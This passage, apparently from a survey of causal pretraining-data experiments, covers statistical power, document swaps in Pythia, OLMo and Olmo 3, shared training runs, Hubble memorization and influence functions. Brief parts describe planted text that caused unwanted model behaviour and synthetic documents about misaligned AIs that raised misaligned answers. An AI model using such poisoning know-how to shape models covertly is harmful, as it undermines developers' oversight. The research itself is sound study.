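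Three runs per condition can be enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compared model architectures with three seeds each and detected a difference of 0.015 nats per token. Benchmark scores after reinforcement learning are often much noisier. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the standard deviation between runs was about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 runs per condition. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, and a 2-point gain would take about 99 per condition.

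Those figures are for unpaired runs. Giving the treated and control runs the same seed reduces the number of runs needed only if their outcomes are positively correlated. Speck and Shepard found a correlation close to zero between the two story models on the loss barrier, so matching them by seed barely reduced the number of runs needed.

The minimum detectable effect is uncertain because σ is an estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which estimated the spread of a speech model's results from six runs, cautions that its estimates of how many seeds are needed are accurate only to an order of magnitude. With eight pairs, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to twice the estimate, so the minimum detectable effect of 0.025 for the Harrington story could be anywhere from about 0.016 to 0.051. The minimum detectable effect is mainly useful for planning, and the confidence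 interval is more informative once the experiment is finished.

### Documents, passages and runs

Banaei and colleagues trained only one treated model, but they could detect much smaller effects than Speck and Shepard could with eight pairs. For Banaei and colleagues' 4,832 pairs of documents, the same formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.0012 nats per token, a twentieth of the figure for the Harrington story.

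This works because a separate coin flip decided whether to include each document. The document is then the unit of analysis, and thousands of documents support a claim about the average effect of inclusion in that run. They don't show how much the average would vary if the team repeated the treated run with another seed. AI2's second control run gave the same estimate, but it changed only the control side of the comparison.

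A general trait, such as benchmark accuracy or political bias, belongs to the whole model. One treated run and one control run give a single difference in that trait, however many documents the team swapped. More test questions make the measurement of those two models more precise, but leave the variation between runs untouched:

variance of the difference = variance between runs + variance between questions / number of questions

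Suppose the difference in accuracy between a treated and a control model varies by 1.4 percentage points from one pair of runs to another, and a test with 10,000 questions adds an error of 0.5 points. The combined error is about 1.5 points, and a test with 100,000 questions would reduce it only to 1.4. As *What Broke & Why* stresses, only the spread across independent runs can show how many runs a claim needs. Nadkarni and colleagues would likewise need repeated runs to learn whether their pronoun swaps change gender bias in models trained this way.

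Whole-batch swaps fall in between. Each batch that Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted held about 512 sequences, but all the sequences in a batch shared one learning rate and one position in training. A claim about how forgetting depends on position is therefore based on nine observations rather than thousands.

Speck and Shepard had 24 treated runs but only one true story and one invented story. More seeds would give a better estimate of the difference between those two stories, but would not show whether other true and invented stories differ in the same way. Each run took 9.8 hours, and they conclude that they would use the same budget for more pairs of stories.

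## Editing the documents behind a chosen behaviour

A team can also start from something a model does, guess which documents are responsible and replace them. The guess is then part of what the experiment tests. If the behaviour doesn't change, that kind of text may not affect it, or the team may have picked the wrong documents.

### Pronouns in Pythia and invented facts in OLMo

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pythia*. They took four models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of the run) before the end of training, then repeated the rest of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the pronouns over the last 21% of training. Measured gender bias fell in every model on two tests, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias.

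The WinoBias result is hard to interpret because the adapted test measured which pronoun the model preferred for a profession. A model that has recently trained on mostly feminine pronouns may prefer "she" for every profession. If half the professions in a test are stereotypically male, a model that always prefers "she" matches the stereotype half the time, as an unbiased model would.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues wrote 120 passages of invented facts, on subjects such as a fictional government of Mars, so they knew the facts were not in the earlier training data. They resumed training OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, from saved checkpoints and replaced part of a batch with the passages. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time, while others appeared once.

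After each exposure, the log-probability of the fact rose within a few steps and then declined. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. Exact repetition produced larger gains than rewording at first, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were similar. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. More pretraining before the exposure made no clear difference.

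The remaining share of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure, so each doubling of that number reduced it by about the same amount. Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact has to recur before the model loses the previous gain, or it will never become probable enough to appear in an answer. This would explain why models know few rare facts, but Chang and colleagues inferred the threshold from their injected passages and did not test it on real ones.

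### From a test question to its documents

For a real fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, a team first has to find the relevant documents. Nadkarni and colleagues select test items that show the behaviour, match training documents to those items, and then modify the matched documents before retraining from a checkpoint.

The study of facts used 12 relations from ParaRel, a collection of facts that each link a subject to an object. The model completed a sentence such as "The capital city of France is" by ranking a list of candidate answers. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly and kept doing so until step 10,000 for OLMo 2 1B or step 30,000 for OLMo 2 7B. This rule excludes many lucky guesses.

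They then searched the training data just before that checkpoint for documents containing both names. They replaced these with unrelated documents from the next stretch of training data, then retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for 150. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that contained either name. They repeated each training run five times.

| Model and steps | Target facts | Documents with both names | Documents with either name |
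|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

The target counts are for the first version. In the second, they were slightly lower for the smaller model.

Replacing documents that contained both names lowered accuracy on the target facts in all four cases, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that contained either name suppressed learning completely.

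They also ran the experiment in the other direction. For facts that the model learned one checkpoint later, they moved the documents containing both names from that later stretch of training into the earlier one, replacing unrelated text. Accuracy rose well above the baseline, though the model still didn't learn some of the facts. The earlier stretch kept its own documents about these facts, so the model trained on a larger amount of relevant text as well as getting it sooner.

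### Matching questions without two names

For many questions, such as what herpetologists study, no obvious pair of names identifies the documents that teach a model the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore used search methods for three multiple-choice tests. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the question's.

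The experiment replaced the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question. The table gives accuracy on the target questions, averaged over three runs, and the share of training tokens replaced. Always choosing the most common answer scores 25% to 28%.

| Test and model | Unmodified data | BM25 matches replaced | Dense matches replaced | Tokens replaced (BM25 / dense) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
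| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 18.9% / 10.3% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 26.0% / 14.3% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 5.1% / 3.2% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 8.4% / 5.1% |
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 17.9% / 10.9% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 16.0% / 9.7% |

BM25 had the larger effect every time, which suggests that it is better at finding the documents that matter, but it also replaced about 60% to 80% more text. Both methods chose the same number of documents per question, but BM25 chose longer ones, and for SciQ its choices for different questions overlapped less. Per percentage point of text replaced, dense retrieval had the larger effect in four of the six comparisons. This measure is probably unfair to BM25, because exploratory runs with 2,000 documents per question gave nearly the same results as runs with 1,000. A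 fairer test would replace the same number of tokens with each method.

Separate evidence suggests that BM25 finds more relevant text. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate the 20 best matches for each question, and BM25's matches scored higher on every test. But depending on the test and method, only 9.8% to 61.3% of the rated documents contained enough information to answer the question, and 39.8% to 91.8% were on a related topic. These figures are rough because GPT-5's ratings agreed only moderately with a human annotator's.

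Imperfect matching usually makes a real effect look smaller, because some of the documents that teach the answer stay in the training data. It also makes the replaced text less specific. If most of the 1,000 documents for a question about reptiles are about biology in general, removing them partly tests how much the model depends on biology text. Researchers can also use gradients to look for influential documents, but those methods have errors too.

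Adding the matched documents usually raised accuracy on questions the model hadn't yet learned. BM25 matches raised accuracy from 11.9% to 59.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model on SciQ. The smaller model improved less, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 15.2% to 13.6% with dense matches.

### Why unmodified data gives 89.8%

The SciQ target set included only questions that the original 1-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the model on the same data, accuracy was 89.8%. Repeated runs differ slightly, so some answers that were barely right the first time were wrong the second time.

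Replacing the BM25 matches therefore lowered accuracy by 41.5 points, from 89.8% to 48.3%. A comparison with the original checkpoint would have given a drop of 51.7 points, about a fifth of which came from how the questions were selected. For the smaller model on MMLU with dense retrieval, the same mistake would have given a drop of 14 points instead of 3.8. Selecting questions that the model gets wrong creates the opposite bias, because the model gets some of them right in a rerun on unmodified data.

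A second control uses items that the team didn't target. If the new documents had made the model worse overall, its accuracy on other facts would have fallen too. In the ParaRel study, that accuracy barely changed.

This is good evidence against general damage, but the control is imperfect. The comparison group contained all the remaining facts, about 9,000, and must have included many that the model already got wrong. Accuracy can't fall on those, so the average could hide losses on facts the model knew. A stronger control would be to pick a random half of the newly learned facts and replace documents only for those. The untargeted half would then be as new and as fragile as the targeted half, although some documents would bear on both.

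### Filler, timing and amount

The filler in the ParaRel study was ordinary training text without the target names. In the multiple-choice study, it came from the worst-matching documents in the next stretch, so that experiment compared the text most like the test questions with the text least like them. Random filler would probably have produced smaller drops, because some of it would have been about science.

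The team tested each model at the end of the 150 or 500 modified steps, so they measured whether it knew a fact by that checkpoint. If training had continued on ordinary data, later documents about Paris could have taught the model the fact anyway, and the swap would only have delayed its learning. Continuing the run would test this, but the filler came from the data the model would train on next, so the model would soon train on those documents twice. Taking the filler from much later in the corpus would avoid that.

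The models had also trained on unmodified data for at least 1,500 steps before the swap. Similar documents in those steps may explain the accuracy that remained after documents containing both names were removed. Nadkarni and colleagues mention this possibility. They also mention that the model may link the two names through several documents that each contain only one of them.

The size of the edit matters most when interpreting the complete suppression. Replacing every document that contained either name changed 28% to 53% of the tokens, while replacing those that contained both changed 1% to 8.5%. The larger edit also shifted word frequencies more, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.047 to 0.096, compared with 0.003 to 0.017.

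Such a large edit could lower accuracy without removing knowledge of the fact. The ParaRel test takes the candidate with the highest raw probability as the model's answer. If "Paris" disappears from the training data for 500 steps, the model may give it a lower probability in any context, including after "The capital city of France is". Scoring each candidate by how much the question raises its probability would check for this, because it cancels a general drop in the word's probability.

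Another useful check is to replace the same amount of unrelated text. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) includes a control of this type. The researchers trained models on recorded speech from the homes of ten children, removing either the child's own utterances or the same amount of randomly chosen speech. Loss on held-out text was 2.7% higher after removing the child's speech than after random removal, and it was higher for all ten children. Grammar scores didn't differ, but the models scored only about 52% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, so there was little room for their scores to fall.

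### Pronouns near professions

Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated the Pythia pronoun experiment in a more targeted form. A typical WinoBias sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," and the model has to say which person "she" refers to. The researchers measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences where the pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession and those where it doesn't.

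They selected sentence pairs in which the model was right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Then they found training documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. Bias fell in both model sizes, for both male- and female-stereotyped professions, and it fell more in the smaller model.

The answer in this version is a profession instead of a pronoun, so a general preference for "she" is less likely to explain the result than it was for Pythia. But the edit changed every such pronoun in a document, including those that referred to somebody else. To show that the pairing of pronoun and profession matters, the team could change the same number of pronouns in documents that don't mention the professions. The estimates for the larger model are also uncertain because it had only 29 target pairs for male-stereotyped professions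 and 18 for female-stereotyped ones.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to reasoning, using Olmo 3 7B before any fine-tuning. Starting the model's answer with a paragraph break and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%. In the model's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models.

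To test whether that association causes the effect, they repeated part of mid-training on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens, with the same starting checkpoint, data order and seed. They left the first version unmodified and replaced every "okay" with "chicken" in the second. In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for different openings.

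| Opening word | Unmodified | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" also moved to questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

Before the renaming, the model sometimes responded to "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay". Most of the gain is specific to the new cue. Accuracy with "Hmm", which the researchers hadn't edited, rose by 7.1 points, while accuracy with "Chicken" rose by 34.8. Subtracting the first gain from the second, as in difference-in-differences, leaves 27.7 points.

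It isn't clear why accuracy also rose with the unedited openings. Each version had only one run, so the unmodified run may have turned out a little worse than the others by chance. With a differently worded prompt, accuracy without a supplied opening fell from 19.6% to 13.3% after the renaming, so the edit doesn't seem to have improved the model generally.

Wang and colleagues found the same cue effect when they trained on the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data. They replicated it in another open model, SmolLM3 3B, where about 1,500 edits in 1.7 million documents raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. SmolLM3's accuracy without a supplied opening hardly changed. For Olmo 3, they also changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose" in the training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% with "Think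 step by step".

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether text about AI affects how models behave. The researchers trained models with extra synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. Documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 51%, while documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Because the researchers added these documents instead of substituting them for existing text, the comparison with the original model isn't exactly matched. The two modified models received the same amount of extra text, so the 42-point difference between them is a cleaner measure of the content's effect.

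### Contributing, sufficient or necessary

To show that documents contribute to a behaviour, a team has to find that replacing them changes the behaviour more than replacing the same amount of other text does. The study of documents containing both names comes close to this, because the edits were small, accuracy on other facts barely changed, and filler about the same kind of fact gave similar results.

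To show that documents are *sufficient* for a behaviour, the team has to add them to a run that wouldn't otherwise produce it and see the behaviour appear. The result always depends on the rest of the training. The edited traces were enough to make "Chicken" a cue in a model that had already learned some mathematics, but the same edits would have little effect on an untrained model. Nadkarni and colleagues call the removal of every document containing either name "sufficient" to suppress learning, but this doesn't show that any particular documents are enough to teach the fact.

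Showing that documents are *necessary* is harder. The team has to replace them, along with paraphrases and versions in other languages, throughout training and find that the model never learns the behaviour. Replacing documents for 500 steps can't show this. Even if replacement suppresses the behaviour completely, this shows only that the model needed something in a very broad set of documents to know the fact by that checkpoint.

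Training text can also be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. After Wang and colleagues removed "okay" from the mid-training data, the word still worked as a cue, probably because earlier data had established the association; "okay" had already improved accuracy before mid-training. The renaming experiment shows that training associations matter, but someone who had only removed the word might have concluded that they don't.

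The same issue arises in grammar research. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training data. They concluded that a model can learn it from related constructions, without direct examples. But the paper also cites a study in which researchers inserted made-up words into the training data and found that models learned only from direct examples.

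Researchers can also use edits to compare two explanations for why a model avoids a construction. A model may avoid "she disappeared the coin" because the alternative, "she made the coin disappear", is common in its training data, or because "disappear" is common there but almost never takes an object. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) aims to separate these explanations by controlling the training data. Every sentence with the alternative also contains the verb, so removing those sentences weakens both kinds of evidence unless researchers replace them with other sentences that use the verb equally often.

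## Several experiments in one training run

Most substitutions change far less than 1% of the training data, so a single treated run can include many of them, and they can all share one control run. But the substitutions all affect the same weights, so a result attributed to one experiment may partly come from another.

### Ten experiments in fifteen days

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single retraining of OLMo 2 1B (about 1.5 billion parameters), using the same initial weights and batches as the control model. The experiments together changed 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%. The run took 15 days on eight H100 processors, so ten separate runs would have taken about 150 days on the same machine.

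The smallest experiment replaced 19 million tokens to measure how quickly the model forgets whole batches. The largest replaced 1.5 billion tokens with fresh text from the same distribution. Another research group designed it without knowing the details of the other experiments, as a first trial of sharing a run between teams.

The ten experiments together barely changed the model's overall performance. Loss on held-out text was 2.6088 for the control model and 2.6100 for the treated model. Accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.51% for the control and 55.15% for the treated model. The difference in loss is far smaller than the usual variation between seeds, which was 0.007 to 0.008 in the 300-million-parameter models described earlier. The difference in accuracy is 0.36 points, or 36 questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the questions, the standard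 error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

These averages show that the experiments didn't noticeably damage the model. They are weak evidence about whether the experiments affected each other, because two experiments could shift each other's results by several points without changing either average.

### Test questions, mathematics and invented facts

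One experiment measured the effect of benchmark contamination, which is the presence of test questions and their answers in the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions with their correct answers from seven benchmarks. They repeated 8,000 questions 4 times, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times. Four copies raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

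They inserted another set of questions only early in training. After roughly 150 billion more tokens, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant, but the effects of 12 and 36 copies weren't. Oddly, the effect of four copies was also significant. They suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. The control model trained on none of these questions, so its scores on the same groups could show whether the groups differed.

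For the mathematics experiment, they inserted 500,000 synthetic school problems with solutions of up to ten steps, which made up about 0.09% of the training data. They then tested both models on new problems, about 8,000 at each level of difficulty. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so guessing gives 4.3% accuracy.

| Steps in the solution | Control model | Treated model |
|---:|---:|---:|
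| 1 | 39.2% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 11 | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The treated model did slightly better than guessing even on problems longer than any it had trained on. A model with 546 million parameters also learned to solve some of the problems, but one with 179 million did poorly even on the easiest.

A third experiment tested how often a fact has to appear in training before the model learns it. Most studies fix the number of repetitions in advance. Here, a feedback rule changed it during the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about invented subjects and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers to questions about the texts, and compared it with a target:

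target at step s = 0.08 × s / 100,000

If the probability was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps. If it was more than 5% above, the program halved the number. This caused large swings, so from step 19,000 the program limited how much the number could change at once.

The final probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The rule had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text. This is a rough estimate of how much text the model needs, because a different target or schedule would have produced a different total. The paraphrases may also be less informative than naturally written text.

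The feedback rule makes interference harder to notice. If another experiment had made the invented facts easier to learn, the rule would have inserted fewer paraphrases, and the final probability might have stayed the same. The interference would then show up in the number of inserted tokens, so a team using such a rule should treat that number as an outcome too.

### What independence means

Bordt and Pawelczyk define experiments as independent if each one's outcome doesn't depend on which others are in the run. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments S. Independence requires that

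Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the other experiments. If this holds, a team can estimate the effect of experiment i by comparing one run that contains all the experiments with one that contains none:

Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none)

Fully checking the definition is impractical because ten experiments can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. A team would have to train models on each combination with several seeds to compare distributions.

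Five of the ten experiments repeated published studies, including one in which a small amount of planted text caused unwanted behaviour in a model. All five found the same general pattern as the originals. This is encouraging, but the original studies used other models, so the comparison covers patterns rather than exact effect sizes. If another experiment in the same run had changed an effect by 20%, the replication would probably still have counted as a success.

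### Testing for dependence before the run

A check that needs less compute is to try the experiments briefly on an existing checkpoint. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this continual pretraining dependence testing. They started from OLMo 2 1B at step 100,000, with its optimizer state, and trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by text from one experiment. Then they measured the outcomes of *all* the experiments, went back to the checkpoint and repeated the procedure with the next experiment. A final run included all the experiments at once, which replaced about 10% of the data. Together, these runs take about 1% as many steps as the main run.

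The results form a matrix with a row for each set of inserted data and a column for each outcome. Suppose one experiment inserts articles about an invented chess opening and another inserts a guide to chess notation. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, might look like this:

| Inserted data | Questions about the opening | Questions about notation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opening articles | +30 | 0 |
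| Notation guide | 0 | +25 |
| Both | +50 | +25 |

The first row shows that the articles improve answers about the opening and don't affect answers about notation. The guide on its own doesn't improve answers about the opening. But the articles work better when the model can also read the notation, so the two together raise accuracy on the opening by 50 points instead of 30. The experiments are therefore not independent, but only the bottom row shows this, because both cells for the effect of one experiment on the other's outcome are zero.

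To show that the method can find real dependencies, they first applied it to ten benchmarks, inserting the correct answers to one benchmark at a time. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set from the same source, by 6.2 points. The inserted text was about 316,000 tokens, or 0.15% of the text in those 100 steps.

They suggest that the benchmarks depend on each other because their questions are similar. Practice with the question format could also contribute. If format were the main reason, training on any benchmark in the same format should raise ARC-Challenge accuracy by a similar amount, whereas overlapping content should matter only for benchmarks on related subjects.

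The ten experiments showed no significant dependencies on one another. Inserting the mathematics problems raised accuracy on the easiest problems by 45.4 points and left the other outcomes roughly unchanged. The overall pattern was similar with a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### What a short test can miss

The test may be too short to detect slow interactions. Each set of inserted data had about 2.1 million tokens, while the mathematics experiment used 180 million in the full run. If the mathematics problems gradually made the model better at another experiment's task, the effect might not show within 100 steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk also tried the benchmark test with 50 and 500 steps and got similar results, but 500 steps is only 0.5% of the full run.

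Starting from step 100,000 also leaves out everything that happens early in training. In the main run, most of the experiments' text was present from the start, when the model was still learning basic features of language. Repeating the test from an earlier checkpoint, such as step 5,000, would address this.

Interactions among three or more experiments affect only the bottom row, where they can cancel out. If one pair of experiments raises an outcome by three points and another combination lowers it by three, the bottom row looks the same as it would if the experiments were independent. Training with random halves of the experiments would help detect such cancellation. Each outcome also has to be a single number. For mathematics, this was accuracy on one-step problems, so the test could miss an interaction that affects only harder problems.

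Noise also limits the test. To see how much the scores vary by chance, they trained for 2,000 steps without inserting anything and measured each outcome 20 times. They used the difference between the highest and lowest scores as the margin of error in each direction. For normally distributed noise, that difference averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so a dependency of two or three standard deviations would usually fall within the margin.

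The method can't test experiments that remove data from the whole run, such as the one on memorized passages. By step 100,000, the model has already trained on those passages, so leaving them out for another 100 steps makes little difference. Removing data may also cause its own kind of interaction between experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk mention the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed training examples makes other examples more exposed.

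They conclude that sharing a run works best when each experiment changes little data and strongly affects its own outcome. They advise particular care when two experiments target similar behaviour.

### Full-length checks in Hubble

A more direct check is to repeat the full run with fewer experiments. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this as part of *Hubble*, a study of memorization. They trained control and treated models (which they call standard and perturbed) with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. The inserted data included book passages, biographies of fictional people, chats and benchmark questions, chosen to represent risks to copyright, privacy and the validity of tests.

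The text they describe as inserted replaces other text. They placed each item in a gap between two documents in a training sequence, then cut the sequence back to its original 2,048 tokens. The number of tokens and steps therefore stayed the same, which makes this a substitution design. The displaced data is whatever the program cut off. The inserted items averaged about 98 tokens and made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus. The items were never split between two sequences, as ordinary documents can be, which may make them slightly easier to memorize.

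Each item appeared between 0 and 256 times, and the number was chosen at random. The items with no copies serve as withheld data, so a single run shows how memorization grows with repetition. The table gives results for passages from little-read books, using 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each result is the AUC for telling inserted passages from withheld ones by how well the models predict them.

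| Copies | Control model | Treated model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.495 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.540 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.545 | 1.000 |

The control model trained on none of these passages, so its column shows how far the groups differ by chance. With a single copy, the treated model scores 0.539, only 0.017 above the control, which is weak evidence of memorization. The effect is clear from 16 copies onwards.

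The same number of copies had less effect when the model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can dilute sensitive data by training on more text. The longer run also has about five times as many steps, so this comparison isn't a substitution.

Six more 1-billion-parameter models received the inserted data during only one half or one quarter of training. The final model showed no memorization of the data if it came in the first quarter. Placing it in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the same data over the whole run. As with Pythia, the learning-rate schedule may explain why timing mattered more here than in OLMo 2's mid-training, since Hubble's learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak instead of at zero.

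To check for interference, they trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with the inserted data for only one of the three risks. On the corresponding tests, each model behaved much like the one trained on all the inserted data. This is better evidence of independence than a 100-step test because it compares Yᵢ({i}) with Yᵢ(all) over a whole training run. With the control and the model trained on all the inserted data, these runs cover five of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the three pairs. If adding all the data changes nothing, pairs could matter only if their effects cancelled.

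The check takes a lot of compute, which is presumably why they did it only at the smaller size. Each of these runs took 1,130 GPU-hours, compared with 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. The check also can't detect interference between items within a single group.

### Related items in different groups

Interference within a group did occur in ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with omitted words. The control models answered almost none of its questions correctly, while the treated models answered more than half correctly, even among questions with no copies in the training data.

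Wei and colleagues found that many ELLie items share the same first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Because they had assigned each item separately, an item with no copies could share its first sentence with an item that had 16. They decided that ELLie was unsuitable for studying dilution. Assigning all the items with the same first sentence together would have avoided the problem.

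Training on one item can also make a related item harder. WinoGrande, a test of pronouns and common sense, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. The team never inserted both sentences from a pair. The treated models did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on unrelated sentences they hadn't trained on, apparently because they had learned the answer to the first sentence and gave it for the second. Using the partners as withheld data would have made the effect of training look too large, whereas the effect for ELLie looked too small.

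### One run as a randomized trial

Even and colleagues analyse the general case in which a team includes or excludes each of n documents by coin flip, trains one model and compares the included documents with the excluded ones. They prove that random assignment makes this comparison correct on average despite interference between documents, provided that the estimand is the effect of including one document when the others are included or excluded at random.

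The problem is that the errors may not average out. In separate training runs, the outcomes for different documents are independent, so more documents give a more precise estimate. In one run, all the outcomes come from the same model and can shift together. For outcomes between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, they show that the error is at most about

1/√n + α√n + β√n

Here α is the largest effect that changing one training item can have on the model's average loss on new text, and β is the largest effect it can have on the loss on any *other* training item. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from interference.

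With 10,000 documents, the first term is 0.01. The second term is also 0.01 if α is 0.0001, but 0.1 if α is 0.001. Adding documents reduces the first term and increases the others, so a larger test gives a better guarantee only if α and β are small enough.

For many training methods, α is roughly one divided by the number of training items, so it is tiny for a large corpus. The condition on β is harder to meet. Even and colleagues point out that it holds for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, but a language model that makes one pass through its data doesn't fit it that closely. β also depends on the worst case, so a single pair of near-duplicates can make it large. The bound is then too loose to be useful, although the estimate may still be accurate if such pairs are rare. In Even and colleagues' linear regression simulations, one-run and many-run tests gave almost the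 same results.

They don't propose a formula that removes interference from a one-run estimate. Their correction is for confounding in tests of finished models. They train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a document with features x was in the training data, and give each document outside the training data the weight

π(x) / (1 − π(x))

A comparison document that looks 80% likely to be from the training data gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets 0.25, so the weighted comparison group resembles the training documents. In one test, a small model was fine-tuned on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration, and the comparison group was titles from the second Trump administration. Without weighting, the AUC was above 0.95, mostly because the titles differ in style. Weighting lowered it to about 0.6, close to the result when both groups came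 from the Biden administration.

If a coin flip decided whether to include each document, π is one half for every document and every weight is 1. The correction therefore leaves a one-run estimate unchanged and does not remove any error from interference.

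## Influence functions as predictions of a swap

Even with ten experiments in one run, a team can test only a tiny share of the documents in a corpus. Influence functions can cover far more because they use gradients, instead of a new training run, to predict the effect of a small change. Researchers mostly use them to predict the effect of removing an example, but the same derivation also works for replacing one example with another.

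### From extra weight to a swap

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from robust statistics to machine learning. Suppose there are n training examples, L(z, θ) is the loss on example z with weights θ, and R(θ) is the average loss over all the examples. Training finds the weights that minimise R. Now give one example a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

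R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the old minimum the gradient of R is zero, so the gradient of the new sum is just ε∇L(z). The weights have to move until the total is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of R, which records how much each part of the gradient changes when each weight changes. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ, so

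HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Replacing z with z′ moves a weight of 1/n from one to the other. For an outcome f, such as the log-probability of an answer, the predicted change is

Δf ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z))

The bracket is the difference between how the two examples push the weights. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data, since the weights move further in directions which that data barely constrains. ∇f converts the movement into a change in the outcome.

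The two examples don't have to be similar. Koh and Liang point out that the formula shifts weight gradually from one to the other, so it also applies to text, where a word can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. They did not test it on text.

The formula is exact for a simple average. Take ten numbers with a mean of 4, one of which is 2, and let the loss on a number z be ½(θ − z)². The gradient is θ − z, the Hessian is 1, and the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean. Replacing 2 with 5 gives a predicted change of

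−(1/10) × [(4 − 5) − (4 − 2)] = 0.3

The sum of the numbers rises by 3, so the mean does rise by exactly 0.3.

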